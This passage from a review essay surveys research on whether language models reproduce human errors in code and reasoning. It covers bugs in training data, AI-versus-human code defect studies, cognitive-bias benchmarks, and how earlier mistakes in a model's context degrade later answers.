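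They did this with a tool called Data Portraits, which keeps a compact record of the collection instead of the full text. It divides each file into consecutive stretches of 50 characters, ignoring spaces, and stores a short code computed from each stretch. Any 99 characters copied from a file must contain at least one complete stretch, wherever the copy begins, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues extended shorter lines to 99 characters with the code on either side. The tool wrongly reports a match about 0.1% of the time. The matching stretch always includes the middle of the extended line, but it can miss the characters that the fix changed. The test may then count both versions as seen when the collection held only one.

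| Versions found in the training data | Pairs | Share | Average number of commits before the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 11,286 | 67% | 4,735 |
| Only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 6,373 |
| Both | 2,169 | 13% | 9,328 |
| Only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 14,152 |

The models then completed each piece of code five times at a temperature of 0.8. In all four groups, they wrote the bug more often than the fix. They wrote the bug most often when the training data contained only the bug, and least often when it contained neither version. Training on only the fix made the StarCoder2 models slightly more likely to write the fix, and made little or no difference to SmolLM3. StarCoder2's three sizes, from 3 to 15 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

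The increase after training on the bug is the most direct evidence in these studies that code models inherit particular slips. But the comparison wasn't an experiment, because nobody randomly assigned bugs to the groups. Bugs in the "only the bug" group had survived more than twice as long as average, and bugs that programmers overlook for that long may be ones to which any model would assign a high probability. The models also preferred the bug when the collection contained neither version, so copying the exact line can't fully explain the results. They may have learned the same habit from similar code elsewhere.

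### Writing the bug while rating the fix higher

Al-Kaswan and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the models gave to the tokens of each version, and the fix scored higher on some of these measures. One measure scores each line by the probability of its least probable token. For StarCoder2-7B, the fixed line scored higher than the buggy line in 76% of pairs when the training data contained neither version, and in 78% when it contained only the bug.

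Other measures depended on the training data. Perplexity, which summarises how improbable the tokens are on average, was lower for the fix in 62% of pairs when only the fix had been in the training data, and in 44% when only the bug had been.

Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that the model has learned that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation is that, ignoring temperature, the probability of a model writing a line is the product of the probabilities of all the line's tokens, so the buggy line can be more probable overall even if it contains the least probable token. Suppose the three tokens of a buggy line have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and those of the fixed line have 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3. The fixed line's least probable token is more probable than the buggy line's, at 0.3 to 0.2, but the model writes the bug 16.2% of the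 time and the fix only 7.5%.

Counting pairs can mislead in the same way, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. For example, a model might give the fix a probability of 2% and the bug 1% in 70 out of 100 pairs. In the other 30, it might give the bug 40% and the fix 10%. The fix is more probable in 70% of pairs, but generating one completion for each pair would produce about 13 bugs and 4 fixes on average.

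The least-probable-token measure may also not detect correctness at all. It favoured the fix less often when the model had seen only the fix (68%) than when it had seen only the bug (78%), although learning from the fix should have the opposite effect. Length may be partly responsible, since a longer line has more chances to include an improbable token. The fix was the longer version in 59% of the pairs where the model had seen only the fix, and in 48% of those where it had seen only the bug.

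The type of bug also mattered. When the programmer had used a wrong operator, such as a plus for a minus, the models favoured the fix whichever version they were trained on. When the slip was a wrong number, they tended to favour the version they had seen, perhaps because little in the surrounding code shows which number is right. For errors in unary operators, such as the sign for "not", the models favoured the bug even after training on only the fix.

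### What a collection of slips leaves out

These tests can't show that a model is more careless than a programmer, even if it writes twice as many bugs as fixes. ManySStuBs4J and Defects4J contain only places where a programmer made a mistake, so the human error rate there is 100%. Codex repeated the mistake in 26% of them. If such a bug occurs once in 1,600 lines of human code, repeating 26% of them would produce about one every 6,100 lines. How many new bugs Codex would add to the other lines is unknown, because it didn't write those lines in the test.

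A collection of recorded bugs also over-represents code where mistakes are likely. Suppose programmers write a million ordinary lines, with slips in 0.1% of them, and 1,000 error-prone lines, with slips in 60%. They make 1,000 slips on the ordinary lines and 600 on the error-prone ones, so the error-prone lines supply 38% of the recorded bugs but make up only 0.1% of the code. A model that imitated these programmers perfectly would err on 0.16% of all lines. Tested only on the recorded bugs, it would repeat about 23% of them, roughly 140 times its true error rate.

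The collections also leave out bugs that nobody has found, and probably many that programmers corrected within a few commits. The remaining bugs got past testing and perhaps a colleague's review, so they are likely to look plausible. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on ordinary lines from the same files, and it reproduced 30% of them exactly, compared with 12% of the fixed lines. Lines where people slip are therefore harder for the model too. But the ordinary lines had no buggy version to compare with, and a line that differs from the original may still be correct, so this comparison doesn't give an error rate either.

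The same problem affects a comparison that favours the model. Owura Asare, Meiyappan Nagappan and N. Asokan tested Copilot at 152 places in C and C++ code where a person had introduced a security vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit). *The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) summarises the study as finding that Copilot is not as bad as people at introducing vulnerabilities, and that the result depends on the type of vulnerability. People had failed at every one of these places, so Copilot only had to avoid some of the flaws to look better.

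### People and models on the same tasks

A fairer comparison gives people and models the same tasks, without choosing tasks because of the errors in them. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) made this comparison in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, using 285,249 Python functions and 221,795 Java functions from public projects. Three models each wrote a version of every function from its description. Automatic checkers then scanned the human and model versions for defects and, separately, for security vulnerabilities. The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning.

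| Author | Python, defects | Python, security | Java, defects | Java, security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 5.6% | 34% | 3.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 39% | 8.0% | 35% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 61% | 8.0% | 70% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62% | 5.7% | 27% | 6.1% |

The models' code and people's code did not differ consistently in defects, but all three models' code had more security warnings than people's in both languages. The models' functions were about half as long as people's, so the security gap per line is wider than the table shows.

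These are warnings rather than confirmed bugs, and some reflect how the study was set up. In the human Python code, 47% of the defects are violations of a single rule against using parts of a program marked as internal. Programmers often break this rule on purpose. Each model's most frequent Python warning was for an argument that the function accepts but never uses. Cotroneo and colleagues gave at least two of the models the first line of the human function, which lists its arguments, and the models often wrote a simpler function that ignored some of them.

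The security warnings differed in kind as well as number. Human Python code had 2,243 warnings for command injection, where a program passes outside text to the operating system in a way that lets an attacker run commands, while the models' code had between 7,318 and 13,419. People failed to check for unusual conditions more often, which led to 13,157 warnings, against 1,539 for ChatGPT and 8,214 for Qwen. In Java, the models were more likely to leave debugging output in place and to write sensitive information to log files.

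Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, added 280,518 C functions, for a total of 787,562. They reused the earlier Python and Java functions, so the agreement on those languages is not independent confirmation. In C, the security result was reversed for the most serious problems, with human-written code getting more high-severity warnings about unsafe memory use than the models' code.

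Improta and colleagues also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks. The checkers found defects in about two thirds of its answers and security problems in about one third. The tasks came from a benchmark of functions that had already proved prone to such problems, so these figures, like those from ManySStuBs4J, don't measure an overall error rate.

Mahmud and colleagues ran the programs instead of relying on warnings. They collected 8,918 C++ programs for 851 programming-contest tasks. Three open models (Gemma 3 27B, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B) wrote 7,223 of them, and people wrote the other 1,695. Software monitored each program as it ran and reported illegal operations, such as writing outside the memory set aside for a list. It found them in 9.3% of the AI programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones. After adjustment for task difficulty and the number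 of tests each program passed, the odds of an illegal operation were about twice as high for AI code.

The human programs had an advantage, however, because all of them were accepted contest solutions. The programmers may have corrected several errors first, while the models' programs were first attempts. Among programs that passed every available test, the order was reversed, with violations in 1.8% of AI programs and 3.6% of human ones. This comparison is also uneven, because only 19% of the AI programs passed all their tests, compared with 75% of the human ones, and the AI programs that passed may mostly have been for easier tasks.

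The AI and human programs also differed here in their kinds of violation. Integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it, was about eight times as common in the AI programs. Writing or reading past the end of a block of memory reserved while the program runs was about ten times as common. Reading outside the bounds of an array was more common in human code. In one overflow, Gemma stored the input in a variable that could hold very large numbers but counted its steps in a smaller one, and large inputs pushed the count past the smaller variable's limit of about two billion. Programmers make this error too, but a contest's tests can expose it before their solution is accepted.

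An error that is rare in accepted or widely used code may still have a human source, because models also train on tutorials and quick examples, where leftover debugging output and passwords written into the code are common. Unused arguments are harder to trace to human habits, because they seem to come from the models' tendency to write a shorter, simpler function than the one described. Experiments that change the training data, such as fine-tuning on insecure code, can test more directly which errors are inherited.

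## Do language models make human errors of judgement as often as people do?

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how often people make errors of judgement, whereas collections of bugs record where programmers made mistakes but not how often. Researchers can put the psychologists' questions to a model and check whether it gives the same wrong answers as people, and as often. A model might repeat a human misconception far more often than people do, or it might get as many questions wrong as people but different ones.

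### Misconceptions and trick questions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects such as health, law, finance and politics. People answered 94% of them truthfully. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, so it gave untruthful answers about seven times as often as people did. Many of the models' false answers repeated popular misconceptions. A misconception that few people hold can still be common in text, partly because writers repeat it to correct it.

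The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues say we should expect this if models learn false answers from their training text, and they recommended training models to do something other than imitate text from the web. Developers have since made such training routine. All the models in the test are older than ChatGPT, so their 2021 scores are a poor guide to current systems.

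Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern across a longer series of OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to GPT-4. They used puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, but many people say 40 cents, which would make the potato $1.40 and the total $1.80. The models answered 150 such puzzles, and 455 people answered a few each.

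| Who answered | Right answer | Quick wrong answer | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3 (curie, a smaller version) | 15% | 21% | 64% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models mostly gave vague or irrelevant replies, such as "a lot". Larger models increasingly gave the quick wrong answer instead, until they gave it more often than people did. That answer then became rare in ChatGPT and disappeared in GPT-4.

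The 80% doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-3 had a stronger tendency to make these errors than people do. Hagendorff and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which can turn an error that 55% of people make into one that a model makes every time.

ChatGPT wrote out its working in 97% of its answers, which earlier models had not done. This helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers told GPT-4 to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation, it still solved 88% of the puzzles, and its share of quick wrong answers rose only to 10%.

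They also asked 50 questions that contained a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. They counted a model's answer as a quick error only if the model gave the correct fact when asked for it separately. Like the bus driver who knew what he was driving, the model had the knowledge but didn't use it. The davinci-003 model made such errors on 72% of the questions, compared with 64% for people. Adding an instruction to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions cut the model's rate to 28%. GPT-4 noticed the false assumption 88% of the time without that instruction, compared with 26% for people.

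### Logic and belief

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and people get many of them wrong in predictable ways. When people are told that no artists are bakers and that all bakers are chemists, most conclude that no artists are chemists. That doesn't follow, because some artists could be chemists who don't bake. The valid conclusion is that some chemists are not artists, which people chose only 3% of the time.

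*A Systematic Comparison of Syllogistic Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Eisape, Tessler and colleagues, 2023) compared four sizes of Google's PaLM 2 with 139 people who had answered all 64 types of syllogism. The models were base models, prompted to reason step by step. On the 27 types that have a valid conclusion, people were right about half the time and the best model about 75%. The types that were hard for the models were also hard for people, but the larger models solved several that people usually fail.

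People give varied wrong answers to most hard syllogisms, but on a few, including the one about artists, nearly everyone gives the same wrong answer. PaLM 2 was also consistently wrong on the three clearest of these shared fallacies, and larger models were somewhat more prone to them. The larger models were more accurate than people overall but kept some errors that most people share, as we would expect from the distinction between random and systematic errors.

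However, the comparison leaves out the other 37 types, where the correct answer is that nothing follows. People are reluctant to give that answer, but the models almost never gave it. A model that gets 75% of the 27 types right and none of the others scores only about 32% on all 64. Eisape and colleagues found that asking differently could get models to give the missing answer, so the prompt was partly responsible. They also tested Meta's Llama 2 models, which were about as accurate as people but made different errors, struggling with some syllogisms that people find easy.

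People also judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. Suppose all students read, and some people who read also write essays. Many people accept that some students therefore write essays. If we replace "write essays" with "are professors", far fewer accept the conclusion, although the argument has the same form and is invalid both times. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, wrote new problems to test this and gave them to people and several models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. Both people and models tended to call arguments with believable conclusions valid, whether or not they were. They also had similar overall accuracy and tended to do worse on the same problems.

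The size of the effect depended on the task. When asked only what follows from a statement such as "puddles are bigger than seas", people and models were both highly accurate, and false premises made no significant difference. The hardest task was to choose which two of four cards, reading D, F, 3 and 7, could break the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, but people often choose 3 instead of 7. Most people find the problem easier when the rule is about who may drink alcohol and the cards show drinks and ages. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, and a realistic rule helped them more than it helped people.

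A bias like this can resemble a human one without being inherited from human errors. A model can learn from true statements that students write essays and are rarely professors. That knowledge could make the model favour believable conclusions even if nobody in the training text had ever reasoned badly.

### Are stronger models' errors more human?

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) looked only at what kind of errors models make. It used a psychological theory that people keep several possibilities in mind and discard some too early when new information arrives. For example, suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. We then learn that Sally has a king. About 60% of people conclude that Mary has an ace, because the king seems to show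 that the first half is true. But Sally could have a king even if only the second half is true.

A program based on the theory generated 383 problems on which it predicts that people will commit a fallacy. The researchers gave them to 38 models, ranging from Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, and calculated

fallacy rate = wrong answers that match a predicted human fallacy / all wrong answers

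The rate tended to be higher for models with better scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer (rank correlation 0.36). The share of correct answers averaged 41% and was unrelated to the Arena score. Reversing the order of the premises, which often stops people from committing such fallacies, also turned many of the models' fallacies into correct answers.

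This is modest evidence that stronger models err in more human ways. A linear fit on the Arena score explains only about 13% of the variation in the fallacy rate, and fallacies as a share of all answers didn't rise significantly. Nobody gave the 383 problems to people, so a "human" error here is one that the theory predicts. Richardson and colleagues make no claim about the cause, though they mention that stronger models may train on more examples of fallacious human reasoning.

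A study with human participants seems to support the opposite conclusion. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave very short everyday stories to 142 people and 46 models and asked them to choose between two ways of filling a blank. In one story, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The answer is colder, since the coffee isn't on the stove, and 79% of people got it right. With stew in place of coffee, fewer than 1% answered correctly.

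Models' accuracy also shifted with such details. Google's gemma-4-12b matched people best, and its results across the types of story had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy. When the researchers switched off the parts of this model that responded most to the particular objects in a story, its answers matched people's much less well. Switching off the parts that responded to abstract relations, such as "north of", did less damage than switching off parts at random.

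Overall, people were right 71% of the time, gemma-4-12b 61%, GPT-5.2 87% and DeepSeek-R1 90%. The two stronger models matched people less closely because they avoided errors that people often made.

In a second group of 70, people who got a question wrong were much more likely to get it wrong again later, and some defended their answers, so they weren't simply guessing or failing to pay attention. But these answers may not all be errors. Almost everyone chose "warmer" for the stew, where guessing would have split the answers evenly. Readers may have assumed that someone who turns on a stove near a stew is about to heat it, which is a sensible way to fill in such a brief story.

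The findings of Richardson and colleagues and of Studdiford and Lupyan are compatible. In an invented example, people usually get 30 of 100 questions wrong. A weak model gets 40 wrong, including 20 of those 30, and a strong model gets only 10 wrong, including 9 of the 30. The strong model's errors are more human, because 90% of them are on questions people usually get wrong, compared with 50% of the weak model's. But the strong model behaves less like a person, because it makes only 30% of the errors people usually make, while the weak model makes 67%.

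### Wrong answers rebuilt as programs

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors in more detail, using a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, every shape turns blue except the odd one out, which turns red. The most common wrong answer makes the rightmost shape red instead. That rule fits the first two examples but not the third, which stays on the screen throughout.

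For each puzzle, the researchers started with a program that solves it correctly. They had a language model propose small edits to the program, ran each edited version, and kept those that produced the same wrong grid as a person or model had given. They found such a version for 49% of the human errors and, depending on the model, for 52% to 63% of the model errors. They then compared the edited programs with the correct ones to see what was wrong with the solver's rule.

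People and models made similar types of error. Both often used a rule simpler than the correct one and sometimes used one that fit only some of the examples. The most common type for both was picking the wrong feature, as with the rightmost shape. This type accounted for 45% of the human errors that the programs could reproduce. The table gives the models' results. Simplification is measured against programs that the same procedure produced for correct answers.

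| Model | Puzzles solved | How much shorter its error programs were | Errors from picking the wrong feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 12% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 72% | 19% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 23% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 29% | 43% |

People solved about 60% on a single attempt. The three GPT-OSS rows come from one model, with the same training data, that wrote different amounts of reasoning before answering. At low effort, it failed nearly three times as many puzzles and used simpler rules. LeGris and colleagues suggest that both people and models settle for a rule that seems good enough when a longer search would take more effort. This explanation is more likely than copying, because training text probably contains few human errors on these puzzles.

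The similarity didn't extend to which puzzles were hard. The rank correlation between people's success on each puzzle and a model's was only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' correlations with one another ranged from 0.49 to 0.82. The researchers also trained classifiers to tell people's error programs from a model's. The classifiers did fairly well when the model was less accurate than people, but not reliably better than chance when it was more accurate. This agrees with Richardson and colleagues' finding that stronger models' errors look more human.

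These results cover mistakes in Reason's sense rather than slips, because the researchers discarded answers that were within two squares of being correct, many of which were probably misclicks. The method also can't easily represent rules more complicated than the correct one, since it can replace lines of a program but not add any. It left about half of the human errors unexplained.

### Simulated people who are too accurate

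If models simply reproduced human behaviour, they should make human errors when asked to play people. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tested this by having models complete the records of imaginary experiments with named participants. The models showed some human failings at roughly the human rate. In Stanley Milgram's obedience study, 26 of 40 people (65%) followed instructions to give what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest voltage. In the simulation, 75 of 100 imaginary participants did so. The study is so well known that the model may have learned the result directly.

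The simulated people were much less like real people when they had to estimate quantities. Real people's guesses on general-knowledge questions vary widely, but with the most recent of six GPT models, most of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer to all ten questions, including the melting point of aluminium (660 °C). ChatGPT and GPT-4 did the same. Aher and colleagues call this "hyper-accuracy distortion". They also asked GPT-4 for a story about a five-year-old who wonders how long it would take to drive to the moon. In the story, the child divides 238,900 miles by 60 miles per hour and gets 3,982 hours, or 166 days.

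Earlier GPT models didn't show this distortion, so the researchers suspect that training for truthfulness causes it. But the later models were also generally larger, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of training from those of size. Whatever the cause, a model trained on text containing a great deal of human ignorance can still fail to reproduce that ignorance when doing so would be appropriate.

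In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can answer more like a particular person when given more information about them. They surveyed 1,052 American adults, interviewed each for two hours, and had them play five games for real money, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to share with a stranger. In an update to the study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5.5 to answer as each person, giving it either basic facts such as age, gender and race, or the person's surveys and interview.

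The fuller information roughly halved seven kinds of distortion. For example, the spread of the simulated survey answers was 70% of the real spread with basic facts alone, and 87% with the surveys and interviews. The exception was "hyper-rationality", the tendency to choose whatever earns the most money. On the researchers' scale, real people scored 0.013, and the simulations scored 0.042 with basic facts and 0.043 with the fuller information. The fuller information also didn't improve predictions of individual choices in the games, which were about as accurate as assuming everyone makes the average choice.

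Park and colleagues also fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers, including their choices in the games. This reduced most of the distortions further but didn't bring the model's choices in the games reliably closer to people's. The simulated players now contributed too much to others instead of keeping too much for themselves.

Hyper-rationality is weaker evidence about error than hyper-accuracy, because a person who shares money with a stranger has given up some earnings but hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The games do show that a model's choices can differ from people's in a consistent direction, even when the model has detailed information about the person and is told to imitate them.

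### Where human-like biases come from

Models could acquire biases during pretraining or during later fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the two by fine-tuning each of two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own set of instructions and answers and, separately, on the other model's set. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings, because chance alone can change how biased a model turns out.

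They then measured 32 biases by asking each question with and without something expected to sway the answer. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked what share of a budget the model would allocate, and in one version first asked whether it would allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means a bias in the direction expected of humans.

Models built from the same pretrained model had more similar patterns of bias than models fine-tuned on the same data. On a standard measure of grouping, where 1 means perfect separation and 0 means heavy overlap, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by fine-tuning data scored 0.03, so the groups overlapped a good deal either way. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned.

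Some biases became visible only after fine-tuning. On valid arguments, T5's score for belief bias went from −0.03 before its original fine-tuning to 0.50 after it. OLMo's went from 0.04 to −0.32, which is the opposite of the human bias. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the two models' fine-tuning data, most versions of each model were still biased in their original direction. They conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency and fine-tuning affects how it shows.

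This doesn't establish that the biases come from human errors in the pretraining text. OLMo and T5 differ in design as well as data, and either could explain the difference in their scores. OLMo's reversed score is also hard to explain as copying, because the people who wrote its training text presumably don't have the reversed bias.

*Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) gives later training a larger role. It compares three versions of GPT-3: the original, one fine-tuned to follow instructions, and one also trained on human feedback, a form of preference training. The tasks covered grammar, whether sentences sound acceptable, and knowledge of everyday events. The version trained on human feedback was the most human-like, including in its errors, and it was less certain where people disagreed more.

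The two studies don't contradict each other, because Itzhak and colleagues' swap experiment used instructions and answers rather than preferences, and tested different abilities. A base model may also seem unlike people simply because it often fails to answer the question, as the early GPT models did on trick questions. Training it to answer would then reveal both human-like errors and successes.

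Later training can also make human errors much rarer. OpenAI says it made ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 model by further fine-tuning davinci-003, so the two are probably similar in size. Yet the share of quick wrong answers in Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles fell from 80% for davinci-003 to 15% for the ChatGPT model. Preference training alone can't explain the drop, because davinci-003 had already received some. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that OpenAI improved that training for ChatGPT, or that the newer models had seen many similar puzzles, but OpenAI has published too little to establish the cause.

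## Do errors already in view make a model more careless?

Most of the tests described so far asked a model one question in a fresh prompt. In a long task, a model also reads what it has already written, including its mistakes. If those mistakes make further ones more likely, a model that looks careful on short tests could become careless as a long task goes on.

### How one error leads to others

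Researchers who trained machines to drive by imitation ran into this problem early. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a learner's actions affect which situations it meets next. If a car drifts towards the verge, its view of the road is one that a good driver never had. Behaviour cloning has given it no example of what to do there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

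Suppose the learner departs from the demonstrator's action with probability ε in the situations the demonstrator visited, and each step of the task costs between 0 and 1. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state the earlier result as

J(learner) ≤ J(demonstrator) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost over T steps. The square appears because there are T chances to go wrong, and each error can spoil up to T steps.

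A learner with a 1% error rate takes one wrong step on average in a 100-step task if each error affects only its own step. If the errors are also independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the learner instead never recovers, so that every step after the first error is also wrong, the expected number of wrong steps is the sum of 1 − 0.99^t for t from 1 to 100, which is about 37. In a 10-step task it would be about 0.53, so making the task ten times longer produces about 70 times as many wrong steps.

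Many real errors are easier to recover from. If the demonstrator could get back on course within a few steps of any error, a learner trained on the situations its own actions lead to can keep the extra loss proportional to T. Ross and colleagues designed the DAgger training method to do this.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no method can avoid error that grows with the square of T. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found assumptions under which plain behaviour cloning avoids it. The learner must use the cross-entropy loss, as language models do, and the same parameters at every step. The demonstrator must always act the same way in the same situation, and the family of models must include one that matches the demonstrator. Under these assumptions, as in the guarantee that Rohatgi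 and colleagues describe, the limit on the learner's distance from the demonstrator doesn't rise with the length of the task, so the extra error grows only in proportion to T.

People don't always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that when demonstrators vary like this, error can again grow with the square of the sequence length unless mistakes are recoverable. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that changing the token-by-token loss can't prevent the growth in error that occurs when no model in the family matches the demonstrators.

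Under this theory, a model makes errors because its input is unfamiliar. But pages with mistakes are familiar to a language model, because human text contains many of them. The model may have learned very well what usually follows a mistake.

### Buggy examples in the prompt

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested whether seeing buggy code made Codex write worse code. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 short programming problems. For example, a function meant to list the planets between two given planets returned nothing if the first was farther from the sun. Codex received three solved problems, with solutions that were either all correct or all buggy, followed by a new problem. The researchers ran tests on its answers to 158 problems.

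Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger versions of the model. A comment telling it to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that the larger versions still wrote correct code more often than the smaller ones, even after buggy examples. It attributes the widening gap to imitation of the training text, where bugs are more likely to follow buggy code than correct code, so predicting more bugs after buggy code is accurate.

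An invented example shows how strong this effect could be in a perfect imitator. Suppose 90% of programmers get 1% of their lines wrong and the other 10% get 20% wrong. On the first line of a file, the imitator makes an error 2.9% of the time. If that line is wrong, the probability that the author belongs to the careless group rises from 10% to 69%, and the imitator's error rate on the second line rises to 14%. If both lines are wrong, the rate on the third is almost 20%.

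Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that Codex did badly because the buggy prompts were unlike anything in its training data. They reason that public code contains plenty of poor work and that they chose common kinds of bugs, such as counting one item too many.

### A history of wrong sums

The buggy examples came from the researchers, and Codex saw only three at a time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors in what appeared to be the model's own history. Models were given a list of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

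Accuracy still fell as the task went on. By turn 15, Qwen3-32B had made an error in more than half of its runs, which implies an average error rate of at least 4.5% per turn. Earlier errors can't explain that figure, because a run drops out of the count at its first error. To measure the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and checked the model's answer at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

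Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when every earlier answer was correct, so the length of the history caused part of the drop. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

Using a larger model solved the problem of long histories, but not of errors in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but less accurate when it contained errors.

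Reasoning before each answer worked much better, at least in models trained to do it. Qwen3 models trained to reason through reinforcement learning were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training makes a model more likely to complete the task than to continue the text. They also note that the models' reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Prompting models without this training to reason step by step didn't remove the effect.

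Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns also helped it keep going for longer. This suits the task because the model needs only the latest total, but many real tasks depend on something that happened much earlier.

Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary, with mixed results. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks added so much text that the models reached the limit of what they could read at once, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely benefited, and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check itself.

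Sampling several answers at each turn and taking a majority vote improved Gemma 3 12B only slightly. All the samples at a turn follow the same history, so if that history makes one wrong answer likely, that answer can win the vote.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on household tasks described in text. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment because they are based on descriptions of repeated mistakes, and an agent may repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

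### Failed attempts at the same problem

Developers often show a model a failed attempt and ask for a better one. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Contextual Drag* with 11 reasoning models on eight tasks covering mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model saw one or two wrong solutions to the problem and was told to check them before writing its own. Accuracy was typically 10 to 20 percentage points lower than when the models saw no earlier solutions. The table shows results for 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition.

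| Model | No attempt shown | One wrong attempt | Two wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 49% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |

The strongest models' performance dropped only slightly, although Cheng and colleagues tested them only on mathematics. They also limited every task to problems that good open models solved only some of the time, so the average drop may be smaller on easier problems.

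Telling the model that the attempt was wrong didn't restore its accuracy on most tasks. Even when GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, it did much worse than with a fresh start. The Nemotron models partly recovered when they recognised the error, and sometimes did better than before. Having the models pick out the useful steps from the attempt recovered much of the loss, but not reliably. Fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error also helped, but made it worse at using correct attempts.

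These results seem to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that reasoning removes the effect of earlier errors. The findings probably differ because of what the models had to read. In the running-sum task, the history contained only totals, which the models could ignore when reasoning. Cheng and colleagues' models had to examine a full solution to the problem they were working on, which could lead them to a wrong method as well as a wrong answer.

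Voting also worked better here. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate when it repeatedly revised its previous answer, but a majority vote over separate attempts, which had no shared history of errors, became steadily more accurate as the number of attempts grew.

### Small agents that repeat a failed call

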